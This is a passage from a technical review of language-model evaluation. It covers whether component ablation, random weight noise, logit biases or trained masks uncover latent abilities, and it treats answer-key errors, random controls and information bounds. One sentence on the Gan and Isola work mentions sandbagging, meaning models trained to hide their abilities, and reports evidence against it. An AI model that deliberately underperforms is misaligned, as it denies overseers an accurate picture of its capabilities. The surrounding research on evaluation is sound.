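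Without its state-space paths, Falcon solved only 3 of 100 GSM8K problems and fell to about chance on the first three tests. Its perplexity on ordinary text rose from 5.6 to 295, yet its TruthfulQA score improved by 4.1 points. Borobia and colleagues suggest that the damaged model may have become less confident in misleading completions. That is possible, because TruthfulQA questions target common misconceptions, and a model that has learned them can score lower than one that has learned nothing.

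But this would not make the damaged model more truthful in any useful sense. The four damaged versions in the table average 24.7% on TruthfulQA, roughly the score expected from guessing among about four options. Falcon started below that level and its scores mostly rose, while Qwen started above it and its scores fell. Removing one type of component from only a third of Falcon's layers also raised its TruthfulQA score slightly in all six cases, which suggests that the intact model's score may have been slightly low by chance.

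Even the largest gain, about 32 questions out of 790, is borderline. If the damaged model's correct answers were unrelated to the intact model's, about 290 answers would have switched between right and wrong, and McNemar's test would give a z of about 1.9, just short of significance.

Damage can look like an improvement in other kinds of test too. Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, removed heads that supposedly caused social bias in Llama-3.1-8B. One removal appeared to lower the rate of unfair answers by 12.7 percentage points, but 31% of the model's responses could not be classified because they neither chose a social group nor declined to choose. Alam attributes the apparent improvement to broken output and excludes it. A test of removal should therefore report how many outputs the marking program could not classify.

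### Gains from a wrong answer key

Errors in the answer key reward damage in a narrower way. If a share e of the questions have a wrong key, then

score = (1 − e)a + eq

where a is the model's accuracy on the correctly keyed questions and q is the share of the others on which it gives the wrong answer that the key requires. A removal that affects only the wrongly keyed questions can therefore raise the score by at most e. With 2% of the keys wrong, for example, they could account for at most two points. That would be enough to cover several of the gains from removing attention heads, but SmolLM3's gain of 13.1 points in arithmetic would require at least 13.1% of the keys to be wrong.

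The gain from random damage should be much smaller than this limit. For example, a test might have 1,000 four-option questions, with the answer key wrong on 50 of them. A model that gives the true answer 80% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly will match the key on about 3 of those 50. If a removal makes the model guess at random on all 50, it will match about 12, which raises its score on the whole test by 0.9 percentage points. But if the removal also makes it guess on 2% of the other 950 questions, it will lose about 10 correct answers, which cancels the gain.

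Larger gains are possible if the errors in the answer keys follow a pattern. For example, several keys might reflect the same misconception, and removing a component that counteracts it would make the model's answers match all of them. Measuring the gain on held-out questions would not reveal the problem if their keys contained the same kind of error.

Errors in the answer key matter even more when experimenters study only the questions that a model failed. In the example, about 20% of the model's apparent failures are errors in the key. For a model that gives the true answer 98% of the time, the figure is about 72%, so an oracle search over its apparent failures would mostly look for removals that make the model answer wrongly, and would count each one as a correction.

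Widely used tests do contain such errors. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) describes a manual check of a subset of MMLU, in which annotators labelled each question by type of error and looked up its original source where they could. It calls the proportion of errors "non-negligible" and reports that correcting them automatically was difficult, even when the error types were known. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues revised questions from fifteen popular tests to minimise wrong labels and ambiguity. They found that label errors had hidden real failures, including mistakes by leading models on elementary maths word problems.

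### Controls for labels and keys

Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on the "yes" questions and its accuracy on the "no" questions. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50%, however common that answer is. LASER's gains on epistemic reasoning probably come from a switch to the more common label, which balanced accuracy would expose. But a threshold shift can still raise balanced accuracy. In the worked example, the two classes are the same size, so balanced accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, just as ordinary accuracy does.

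The shift would be detectable from the AUC, which stays at 0.92. Comparing the AUC before and after LASER's cut would also show whether GPT-J's large gain on guessing gender from biographies was more than a threshold shift.

For tests with more than two labels, a simple alternative is to calibrate the intact and reduced models on the same examples, then compare them on new questions. Calibrating only the intact model would bias the comparison against the reduced model, which may have its own label prior. The calibration should use no more labelled examples than the search for components did.

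Shuffling the options is useful when the experimenter can see only the model's answers. With four options, the experimenter can ask each question four times, moving the correct answer to a different letter each time. A model that always answers A then scores exactly 25%, regardless of the original answer key. Štefánik and colleagues required the right choice in every order, which gives such a model no credit. Yang and colleagues changed the labels themselves, which also tests for preferences that depend on the symbols.

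None of these measures corrects errors in the answer key, so someone has to check the questions, ideally without knowing which answers the removal changed. If checking every question is impractical, the most informative are those that only one of the two models got right, because only they affect the difference in accuracy. Checking only the apparent corrections would bias the comparison, since the key may also be wrong on questions where the removal seemed to spoil the answer.

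## Random changes that help as much as chosen ones

If deleting a component raises a score, the component was not necessarily doing harm, because disturbing the model somewhere else might have helped as much. Held and Yang got about two fifths of their gain on Chinese words when they deleted random heads instead. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to every weight of a language model, and some of the noisy models did better than the original.

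### Guessing new weights

Gan and Isola change each weight in a model by a random number drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003. They make 5,000 variants this way, score each on 200 examples of a task, and keep the best 50. These 50 then answer every new question, and their most common answer becomes the final answer. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, from 10.8% to 63.6%.

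The noise contains no information about arithmetic, and picking one variant out of 5,000 adds at most 12.3 bits of information. If that variant did much better on thousands of new questions, the ability was almost certainly already in the intact model's weights. A gain from random noise is therefore compatible with a latent capability, but it is evidence against the narrower claim that one particular component was suppressing the ability.

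Gan and Isola's explanation is that a well-trained model is surrounded by a "thicket" of nearby models, each an expert at some task, and that the thicket grows denser as models get larger. To test this, they used σ = 0.001 to make 500 random variants of each of several Qwen2.5 models. On GSM8K, the share of variants that scored at least as well as the intact model rose from 0% for the model with 0.5 billion weights to 64% for the one with 32 billion. On Countdown, it rose from 8% to 60%.

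However, if the noise had no effect on ability, about half the variants would still do at least as well as the intact model by luck. Most of the rise may therefore occur because large models tolerate an amount of noise that damages small ones. The share of variants that beat the intact model by a fixed margin, such as 5%, also grows with model size, which is better evidence. But the models' output was partly random in these tests, so some variants would exceed that margin by luck too.

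The evidence that the variants are specialists has a similar weakness. Gan and Isola ranked 500 variants on seven tasks and computed

D = 1 − the average correlation between the rankings on two different tasks

D is 0 if the same variants do best on every task, and 1 if a variant's rank on one task does not predict its rank on another. D rose steadily with model size, and Gan and Isola conclude that the variants around large models are specialists. But D would also be 1 if the variants were all equally good and luck alone determined the rankings. D could be lower for small models because the noise harms some of their variants on every task. To show that the variants are specialists, one would have to check that a variant's rank on half of a task's questions predicts its rank on the other half.

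Some of the gains come from the format of the answers. For Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K, Gan and Isola found that 19.0 points came from questions the intact model had solved but answered in a format the marking program rejected. Another 12.3 points came from questions it had got wrong. Noise also helped the base version of OLMo-3-7B, whose training data and code are public, so they think developers had not trained the models to hide their abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

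Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated the search on 18 models in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, which attributes most of the gain from fine-tuning to a constant shift inside the model. They made 300 variants at each noise level, chose the best 20 on 32 questions, and retested those on 64 others. On GSM8K, an average of 20% of the retested variants beat the intact model by at least ten points. The share was 87% for Qwen2.5-3B and one other Qwen model, but at most 3% for ten of the 18 models. A ten-point gain requires only seven more correct answers out of 64, so luck could account for a share of 3%. The 87% is far too high to be luck, but Qwen2.5-3B is also the model for which Gan and Isola traced much of the gain to format.

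### One variant or fifty votes

An ablated model normally answers each question once, without a vote, so the fair comparison is with a single noisy variant. *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training* (Zhang, Yang and Kasneci, 2026) reports results for single variants and for votes among variants, across five models and five tasks. The table gives the percentages for two of the tasks.

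| Model | Countdown, intact | Best variant | Vote of 50 | GSM8K, intact | Best variant | Vote of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 4.8 | 8.4 | 39.9 | 44.8 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.7 | 9.1 | 52.7 | 58.8 | 59.1 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.0 | 10.4 | 58.4 | 79.8 | 81.4 | 87.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 64.8 | 74.4 | 85.0 | 82.9 | 83.2 | 89.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.8 | 10.7 | 63.6 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 86.7 |

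Across all 25 combinations of model and task, the vote gains 14.4 points on average and the best single variant gains 1.6. In nine combinations the best variant does worse than the intact model.

Voting can help this much because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and spreads the other 70% evenly over 14 wrong answers. In 50 attempts, the right answer should come up about 15 times and each wrong one two or three times, so the vote is almost always right.

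The best variant gains so little partly because much of its score on the 200 examples comes from luck. If the noise switches 40 of the 200 answers at random between right and wrong, the luckiest of 5,000 variants would typically gain nearly 12 points without being any better. Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* when they retested all 200 candidates from one search on GSM8K. Accuracy on new questions rose with the score on the selection examples until that score reached about 80%, then stayed flat as the selection score rose to 88%.

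Estimates of the gain from one variant vary a lot. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K, the gain is 0.3 points in Zhang and colleagues' table and 4.6 points in Cendra and colleagues' own runs with 1,000 variants. Cendra and colleagues also quote a score of 67.9% from Gan and Isola, which implies a gain of 9.1 points.

Much better single models exist near the intact one, at least for Countdown. Cendra and colleagues used a guided search, in which earlier scores determine what to try next. One of ten runs with Qwen2.5-3B found a variant that scored 34.5% on new puzzles, up from 15.5% for the intact model, but they did not find it again in later runs. Zhang and colleagues combined 500 noisy variants into one change to the weights, giving more influence to those that scored well, and kept the change only if it also helped on separate examples. The resulting single models gained 8.1 points on average, and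 Llama-3.1-8B went from 10.8% to 42.3% on Countdown. This method is closer to training than to guessing, because hundreds of scores shape the final weights, but it shows that noise can improve results without voting.

### A random bias on an untouched model

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains from voting and then tested how much of the model needs noise. Adding noise to all the weights raised OLMo-3-7B's score on Countdown from 66.6% to 90.8%. Adding it to any single layer produced much of this gain. Within the first layer, adding noise to a single component, such as one weight matrix, produced at least 85% of the gain.

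They then left the weights alone and added noise only to the logits. Each variant has its own random number εᵥ for every token v in the vocabulary and uses the same numbers at every step of every answer. Its probability for the next token is proportional to

p(v) · exp(σεᵥ)

where p(v) is the intact model's probability. With σ = 2, the value used for OLMo, a token that draws +1 becomes about 7.4 times as probable relative to a token that draws 0. Dufour and colleagues then select the best 50 variants on 200 examples and let them vote, as Gan and Isola do. They call the general recipe perturb-select-vote.

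A bias of this kind cannot do arithmetic. It can lead the model to begin a solution with a different word, and so to work through the problem differently, but the model still does all the computation that depends on the question. The table gives OLMo's accuracy in percent. The vote over ordinary samples uses 50 answers from the intact model, with no selection.

| Task | Intact | Weight noise | Ordinary samples | Logit bias |
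|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 91.7 | 92.1 | 90.7 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.8 | 89.4 | 91.9 |
| MATH-500 | 63.3 | 80.7 | 77.7 | 81.3 |
| OlympiadBench (competition mathematics) | 38.0 | 48.3 | 49.8 | 52.5 |
| MBPP (Python programs) | 64.3 | 76.1 | 74.4 | 73.2 |
| USPTO (types of chemical reaction) | 28.6 | 42.6 | 36.3 | 42.7 |

The weight-noise column comes from 5,000 variants and the logit-bias column from 1,000. With 1,000 variants, weight noise scored 74.7% on MATH-500. Dufour and colleagues also ran both methods with 5,000 variants on four models and seven tasks, using Gan and Isola's released code. The methods showed no statistically significant difference in 22 of the 28 combinations of model and task. The logit bias was significantly better in three, all on Countdown or GSM8K, and significantly worse in three, on USPTO and on a task that involves putting a story's sentences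 in order.

The two teams disagree about how well ordinary sampling works. Gan and Isola report that a vote over samples from the intact OLMo scored only 66.8% on Countdown, barely better than a single answer. Dufour and colleagues measured 92.0% with Gan and Isola's prompts and scoring. If the higher figure is right, OLMo can make this gain on Countdown without weight noise or selection. Selection seems to help weaker models. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, ordinary sampling reached 34.3% at its best setting, while weight noise with selection reached 37.4%.

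On USPTO, where the model sorts chemical reactions into ten classes, the logit bias raised accuracy by making the model predict the most common class more often. It gave slightly higher accuracy than weight noise but lower balanced accuracy (26.7% against 29.7%). The effect was more extreme in the Qwen models. Both kinds of noise raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 6.3% to 31.9%, exactly the score for always giving the most common class. A model that has stopped distinguishing between reactions can therefore show a 25.6-point gain that persists on new questions.

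Dufour and colleagues do not dispute that noise and voting raise scores. They write that their findings "do not rule out useful local structure in weight space" but show that the gains they studied do not require such structure. They tested language models only up to seven billion weights, while the thickets that Gan and Isola describe are densest in models several times larger.

### Small weight changes and large removals

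To explain why noise in the weights and noise on the logits have similar effects, Dufour and colleagues use a first-order approximation. If θ stands for all the weights, ε for the noise and J(x) for the rates at which the logits change with each weight on input x, then

logits(θ + σε) ≈ logits(θ) + σ J(x) ε

When the noise is small, its effect on the logits is therefore roughly the sum of small separate effects, one for each weight, and where the noise enters the network matters little. They tested this approximation on OLMo at the places in a fixed text where noise changed the most probable next token. The approximation predicted the new token correctly in 89.7% of cases at σ = 0.001, 75.9% at 0.002 and 47.2% at 0.004.

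This only partly supports their account. Gan and Isola's main experiments also used σ values of 0.002 and 0.003, for which the approximation is worse. The shift J(x)ε depends on the input, whereas the random logit bias is the same for every input. The evidence that the two kinds of noise are equivalent therefore comes from their similar scores, not from the formula.

Ablating a head changes fewer weights than adding noise to the whole model, but it changes each of them more. If weights have a typical size of 0.02, noise with σ = 0.001 alters each one by about 5%, while zeroing a head alters its weights by 100%. The noise still moves a model with three billion weights farther in total, a distance of 0.001 × √(3 × 10⁹), or about 55, compared with 0.02 × √(10⁶), or 20, for zeroing a head with a million weights. But because zeroing the head removes its entire contribution, the approximation may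 fail for that head and everything downstream of it. An experimenter can check by weakening the head by a tenth and seeing whether the logits move a tenth as far as they do when the head is deleted.

The approximation can be accurate enough to be useful when the removal is very small. Jain and colleagues used a version of it to choose which neurons to delete from their letter-counting models, and deleting them restored the old ability.

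The benefit of voting does not apply to the main experiments with heads and matrices either, since they took one answer from one reduced model. MBPP is the only task that both Zhang and colleagues' noise experiments and Nguyen and colleagues' head removals used. The best noisy variant scored 0.4 points below the intact model on average over five models. Removing heads raised the score in all three models, and at least Llama-3.2-3B's gain of 5.2 points is probably real. The two experiments used different models and different amounts of selection data, so this is weak evidence that choosing heads can do something that random noise does not.

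### Matched random controls

Nguyen and colleagues tried 741 removals on SmolLM3 and chose the one that did best on a discovery set. To match that amount of searching, a proper control would try 741 random ablations of the same size and 741 random logit biases on the same model, choose the best of each kind on the same discovery set, and compare both with the chosen removal on new questions.

Random ablations must be matched in size carefully, because heads in some layers matter more than heads in others. Huang therefore replaced the five chosen heads with random heads from the same layers 1,000 times. On average, the replacements had about an eighth of the chosen heads' effect on the copying task, and none of the 1,000 draws matched it. If k of B random draws do as well as the chosen set, the probability of such a result by luck is about (k + 1)/(B + 1), here 1/1,001.

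A layer can have too few heads for this kind of matching. *Thought Anchors* (2025) describes an experiment that deleted up to 512 heads from a model and compared the effect with that of deleting the same number of other heads from the same layers. In some late layers, the chosen heads made up more than half the total, so the control had to include some of them. The number of heads is also a crude measure of an ablation's size. A better measure is how much the ablation changes the model's predictions on ordinary text. For LASER, a fair control would be a random cut in the same layer that raises perplexity about as much as LASER's cut does.

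Huang was testing for harm and did not select the random heads for their effect. With new test data, this comparison can show that the chosen heads matter more than typical ones, but not that a search among other disturbances would have failed. The random ablations and logit biases need the same chance to be selected, because the best of 741 may be much better than a typical one. The experimenter should also repeat the random search. If none of 19 repeats matches the chosen removal on new questions, the same formula gives a probability of 1/20.

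If the best random logit bias helps as much as the chosen removal, there is no reason to think the removed component was interfering with a computation. In that case, the intact model's computation was already adequate, and the removal only changed which tokens the model was likely to output. If random ablations match the chosen removal but logit biases do not, the gain depends on disturbing something inside the model, but not on removing that particular component. The component has a special role only if removing it helps more than both controls.

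The logit-bias control takes little extra computation for tasks with one-token answers, because the experimenter can store the intact model's logits once and add the biases afterwards. On BoolQ, if the program compares only "yes" and "no", only the difference between a bias's values for those two tokens affects the answer, so choosing the best of 741 random biases amounts to choosing the best threshold. On SmolLM3's arithmetic test, no fixed preference among tokens could supply the right sums. If a logit bias raised that score as much as removing heads did, the gain would almost certainly come from the format or length of the answers.

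## Working subnetworks inside untrained networks

The argument that a gain reveals a latent capability assumes that removing components adds no information to a model. An untrained network is a good test because it has no ability to uncover. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) deleted some of an untrained network's weights and left the rest at or near their random starting values. The network then recognised handwritten digits about as well as a trained one, using information added by the choice of which weights to delete.

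### Deletion as a form of training

The experiment built on work by Frankle and Carbin, who trained a network, deleted the weights that ended up small, reset the others to their starting values and trained again. Zhou and colleagues left out the second round of training. On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, the untrained network scored about 10%, no better than guessing, and deleting weights at random did not help. When they instead deleted the weights that had ended up small in the trained copy, the untrained network scored nearly 40%.

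The mask must have carried the information, because nothing else passed from the trained copy to the untrained network. Suppose training shrinks a weight from 0.05 to 0.01. The mask deletes it by setting it to 0, close to its trained value. If another weight grows from 0.05 to 0.20, the mask leaves it at 0.05. Deletion therefore moves some weights in the direction of training and leaves the rest unchanged. Zhou and colleagues tested this by deleting only weights that had moved towards zero, and the networks trained as well as before or better. When they deleted weights that had moved away from zero, the networks did worse than with random deletions.

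They then trained masks directly. Each weight stayed frozen but had a probability of being kept, and gradient descent adjusted these probabilities using the labelled training images. In some runs they also scaled up the remaining weights to make up for the deleted ones. The table gives accuracy in percent on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

| | No mask | Mask from a trained copy | Trained mask | Trained mask, rescaled | Trained weights |
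|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | about 10 | 79.3 | 95.3 | 97.8 | 97.7 |
| CIFAR-10, two-layer network | about 10 | 22.3 | 64.4 | 65.0 | 69.2 |
| CIFAR-10, six-layer network | about 10 | 24.0 | 65.3 | 76.3 | 78.3 |

The second column uses an improved rule that also deletes weights that changed sign during training. The masked scores are slightly inflated because each is the best score from trying several proportions of deleted weights.

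The MNIST network has about 266,000 weights, so a mask over it can hold up to about 266,000 bits. The labels of the 55,000 training images contain at most 183,000 bits, so the mask could store them all. But the mask did not simply store the labels, since the scores were measured on images outside the training set.

It would be odd to say that the random weights could already read digits. Suppose we swap two labels, so that every 3 counts as a 7 and every 7 as a 3. This is the same as swapping two output neurons, whose random weights come from the same distribution. On average, a mask that swaps these digits is therefore just as easy to find as one that labels them correctly. If a successful mask proved that the weights already contained an ability, the same weights would contain both the ability to label these digits correctly and the ability to swap them.

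### Photographs and translation

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, extended the result to ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs. Their method, edge-popup, gives every frozen weight a score and keeps the weights with the highest scores in each layer. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight w, each step changes the weight's score by

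change in score = −α · g · w

where α is the learning rate. A positive weight with a negative gradient is one that ordinary training would increase, so its score rises. If the gradient is positive, training would shrink the weight, and its score falls. The method thus uses the same gradients as ordinary training, but only to decide which weights to keep. Jain and colleagues multiplied the same two numbers to choose neurons to delete from their letter-counting models.

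An untrained Wide ResNet-50, an image network with 69 million weights, reached 73.3% accuracy on ImageNet when the mask kept 20.6 million of them. A trained ResNet-34 with 21.8 million weights scored the same, and a fully trained Wide ResNet-50 scored 78.1%. The masked network's weights had random signs but the same size within each layer. With weights drawn from a normal distribution instead, accuracy was 67.95%.

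Accuracy also depended on how many possible networks the search could choose from. On CIFAR-10 it was best when the mask kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, and worst near 0% and 100%. Ramanujan and colleagues note that the number of possible masks is largest at about 50%. Keeping very few weights would hurt accuracy for other reasons, but keeping nearly all of them leaves the network close to its random starting point. Wider networks also did better when the number of remaining weights stayed the same, as we would expect if having more masks to choose from helped. *Slot Machines* (2021) instead gave each connection a set of fixed random values and searched for the best one to use. Accuracy on MNIST was 97.0% with two values per connection and 98.2% with eight.

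In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) built a translation model by repeating one layer of random weights with a different mask each time. The layers therefore differed only in which weights the masks deleted. The table gives BLEU scores (higher is better) on a smaller German-English dataset and a larger English-German one.

| | German-English | English-German |
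|---|---|---|
| Masked random layer, random embeddings | 29.45 | 17.29 |
| Masked random layer, trained embeddings | 30.95 | 20.35 |
| The same with a layer twice as wide | 34.14 | 25.24 |
| Fully trained transformer | 34.66 | 27.51 |

The best results depend on trained embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens, so they are not evidence about purely random networks. The network in the first row has no trained weights, and its scores are still 85% and 63% of the fully trained model's. Since the layers share their weights, any difference in what they compute must come from the masks and each layer's place in the stack.

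### Why a random network contains so many others

Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proved that this works for any target network of bounded size. Let the target have l layers of width n and take d input numbers. Its neurons are ReLUs, which replace negative values by zero. No weight matrix may lengthen a vector, and no weight may exceed 1/√m, where m is the number of inputs to its layer. Now draw a random network with 2l layers and weights spread evenly between −1 and 1. If its width is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ there is a mask for which

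|masked network(x) − target(x)| ≤ ε for every input x of length at most 1

The width needed is polynomial in d, n, l, 1/ε and log(1/δ). The mask keeps as many weights as the target has, up to a constant factor.

The proof builds each target weight from random ones. Suppose the target multiplies an input by 0.30, and we accept anything from 0.29 to 0.31. We take a random neuron and delete all its incoming connections except the one from this input. If its incoming weight W and outgoing weight u are both positive, it multiplies positive inputs by uW. About one random neuron in 166 has two positive weights whose product falls in the accepted range. Among 1,000 neurons, the chance that none works is about 0.2%. A second neuron, with two negative weights, handles negative inputs in the same way. Repeating this for every weight gives an approximate copy of the target with twice as many layers.

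This construction is inefficient because it uses one random neuron at a time. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) summarises a later proof by Pensia and colleagues, in which the random network needs to be wider than the target only by a factor of order log(nl). The proof needs less width because it approximates each desired value with a sum of random weights. Twenty weights have about a million subsets, so at least one subset very probably has a sum close to the desired value.

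*The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (2025) proves a similar result for attention and transformers. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) also gives a pruning theorem for random transformers, and warns against interpreting a transformer's overall function from its individual components.

None of these theorems makes a good mask easy to find. Malach and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can always find the best mask, because such an algorithm would also solve a learning problem known to be hard. *Double-Scoring* (2026) treats the existence of good subnetworks as settled and finding them reliably as the remaining problem. Its improved version of edge-popup takes about as much compute as ordinary training, so masking still requires the work of learning, which happens during the search.

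The kind of deletion also matters. Malach and colleagues prove that deleting whole neurons from a random two-layer network is only as powerful as training its last layer, and neither method can efficiently approximate even a single ReLU neuron. Attention heads and layers are also coarse units, but the theorem does not cover them.

### Trained masks in language models

The same method works on trained models. *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models* (2020) froze a pretrained model's weights and trained a separate mask for each task. In *Boosting Large Language Models with Mask Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) took models that had already been fine-tuned until more fine-tuning stopped helping, then trained masks on the same data. The trained mask raised LLaMA-3.1-8B's score on IF-Eval, a test of following instructions, from 59.6% to 65.6%.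 A random mask lowered the original score to 58.8%, and further fine-tuning lowered it to 57.5%.

Zhang and colleagues correctly conclude that a model does not need all its parts to perform well and that deleting some can improve it, but the gain may be newly learned rather than uncovered. In their pilot experiments, gradient descent on the training data chose which 10% of the weights to delete in groups of four to eight layers. Four layers of this model contain roughly 0.9 billion weights, so the choice of which tenth to delete can encode about 400 million bits of information.

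### Counting the bits in a choice

A search that chooses one of M options can add at most log₂ M bits of information, because log₂ M yes-or-no answers are enough to identify any one of them.

Nguyen and colleagues removed up to three heads. A model with 576 heads has about 31.9 million sets of one, two or three heads, so the choice conveys at most 25 bits. LASER's search is smaller. Sharma and colleagues list two types of matrix, 28 layers in GPT-J and seven fractions of the rank, which makes 392 cuts, or 8.6 bits. Some of their best cuts for other models keep 0.4 of the rank, which isn't on the list, but adding it would give only 448 cuts, or 8.8 bits. They also searched a finer grid for GPT-J on CounterFact, but even a choice among 10,000 cuts would convey at most 13.3 bits.

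| Choice | Most it can convey |
|---|---|
| One LASER cut to GPT-J | 8.6 bits |
| Up to three of 576 heads | 25 bits |
| One of 200 layer sequences for each of 500 questions | 3,800 bits |
| Any mask over the MNIST network | 266,000 bits |
| A mask that keeps 30% of Wide ResNet-50 | about 60 million bits |
| Any mask over a billion weights | 1 billion bits |

The third row is the oracle search over layers, in which the choices could supply all the answers. The masks in the last three rows can hold a great deal of learned information, whereas 25 bits can encode only about five letters of the alphabet.

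These are upper limits, and a search may use much less. They also leave out any information that enters through the replacement values.

### How much a search can overstate a gain

The number of options also limits how far the best score on the discovery questions can exceed the truth. For a removal fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality says that its accuracy on n random questions will exceed its true accuracy by more than t with probability at most e^(−2nt²). With M possible removals, the probability that this happens to at least one of them is at most M times as large. Setting that product equal to δ gives

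t = √(ln(M/δ) / (2n))

With 31.9 million sets of heads, 2,000 discovery questions and δ = 0.05, t is √(20.3/4,000), or 0.071. So with 95% confidence, the chosen set's discovery accuracy exceeds its true accuracy by at most about 7 points. For MBPP, which had only 374 discovery problems, the limit is 16 points.

M has to be 31.9 million, although the search tried only 741 sets, because the search used the discovery answers to choose which pairs and trios to try, and any set could have been among them. The intact model's discovery score may also be too low by chance. Allowing for both errors, the discovery gain could be about 10 points too large.

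This is a worst case, and the typical error is smaller because most removals leave most answers unchanged. If each removal switched a random 7% of the 2,000 answers between right and wrong, the luckiest of the 741 removals would typically raise the score by about 2 points by chance. Eight of the twelve gains that Nguyen and colleagues report are below 2.5 points, so they would be hard to tell from luck on the discovery questions alone.

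A held-out test removes the bias because the search did not use those questions, so it could not have selected a set of heads for lucky answers to them. Only one candidate is tested, so M is 1, and chance is as likely to lower the score as to raise it. The remaining error depends on the number of test questions, not the size of the search. This holds only if the experimenters use the test once. If they try several searches and report the one with the best test score, the test questions have become part of the selection.

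The bound is useless for a free mask. For the MNIST network, t exceeds 100 points, yet the trained masks did very well on new images. A held-out test can therefore show that a gain is real even when the search conveyed a huge amount of information, but not whether the ability was in the weights before the search began.

### Large gains from few bits

Removing heads gave SmolLM3 a net gain of 131 correct answers on 1,000 new calculations. If each calculation had a hundred plausible answers, specifying 131 correct ones would take about 870 bits, whereas the choice of heads conveys at most 25. A general procedure for arithmetic would cover all the calculations at once, but writing one down would also take far more than 25 bits. The choice of heads can therefore only select a procedure that the weights already contain, or remove something that interferes with it.

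Experiments that train very few parameters support the same reasoning. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to adjust 13 numbers (26 bytes, or 208 bits, in total) that control a small change to the weights of Qwen2.5-7B. This raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K's word problems from 76% to 91%. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer answers.

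The effect also differed between models. Training a single number raised a Qwen model's score by about five points, while training fewer than five numbers barely improved Llama's. The updates were equally small, so the gain must depend on what the weights already contained.

However, part of the gain probably came from the prompt or the answer format. Elsewhere in the paper, Morris and colleagues list the untrained Qwen2.5-7B at 88.2% on GSM8K, a figure from another study. The 13 trained numbers added only 3.6 points to that baseline, and they raised the MATH-500 score from 64.6% to 74.6%.

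A large held-out gain from a few bits is therefore good evidence of structure in the weights, but that structure may not be a hidden skill. One bit is enough to change which label a model favors. On LASER's epistemic reasoning task, switching from one constant answer to the other would gain almost 26 points, and the gain would hold on new questions. Before treating a gain as evidence of an ability, an experimenter has to check that no equally short rule, such as "give the other label" or "write only the number", would raise the score as much.

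## Where the ability lies when a removal helps

If removing at most three of SmolLM3's 576 heads improved its arithmetic and not just the format of its answers, the procedure for arithmetic must be somewhere in the remaining weights. Those include at least 573 heads and every feed-forward block, so the gain is mostly evidence about the removed heads and barely narrows down where the ability is.

### Necessary, sufficient and suppressing components

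A component is necessary for a task if removing it destroys the ability, sufficient if it can do the task when most of the model is gone, and suppressing if removing it helps. In the invented example about Australia's capital, head C is suppressing. Once head C is gone, head A is both necessary and sufficient, because head A on its own favours "Canberra" by 2.0 to 0.5, and without it the remaining block gives both cities the same logit. Deleting head C does not reveal head A's role, so an experimenter has to keep removing components from the reduced model to find it.

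If either of two heads can supply the right answer alone, each is sufficient but neither is necessary. A component that only fetches something other components need can be necessary without being sufficient. Nanda and colleagues could test for both necessity and sufficiency in their addition model because they knew which frequencies to keep and which to delete. Most of the evidence from larger models is about which components are necessary.

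### Heads and weights that a task depends on

Bair and colleagues found the heads that mathematics depends on by removing random groups of heads and recording the score each time. They then fitted

score ≈ baseline + the sum of xⱼ over the removed heads j

with a penalty that pushes most of the x values to zero. The heads with the most negative values are the ones the task needs most. (A clearly positive value would mark a suppressing head, so the same method could look for those too.) For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, they needed only 100 evaluations. Removing the five heads they found lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 40.6 points, but lowered the average on four general tests by only 1.0.

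Two of the Llama heads account for 35 of the 40.6 points. According to earlier work that Bair and colleagues cite, one tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second. These two heads may therefore only pass the numbers to other components that do the arithmetic. This would explain why the heads are necessary but not sufficient.

Other heads are necessary for nearly everything. Bair and colleagues call them universal heads, and most are in the first two layers. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, after removing a single head.

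| Head removed | Mathematics | Code | Swearing and rhyming | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 1, head 29 | −81.3 | −63.4 | +0.3 | −37.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 0, head 31 | −5.8 | −47.0 | −6.7 | −13.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 0, head 3 | −40.5 | −43.5 | +21.3 | −5.1 |

Without head 29 in layer 1, Llama answered every programming problem in MBPP with the same function, which checks whether a number is prime. The head probably supports something basic that all coherent output requires, rather than being where the ability to program is located.

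The Qwen head is necessary for mathematics and code, but it suppresses swearing and rhyming. Removing it raised the average score on those last two tasks by 21.3 points but lowered the mathematics score by 40 points. An experimenter who tested only swearing and rhyming would see a large gain and could easily miss the loss in mathematics.

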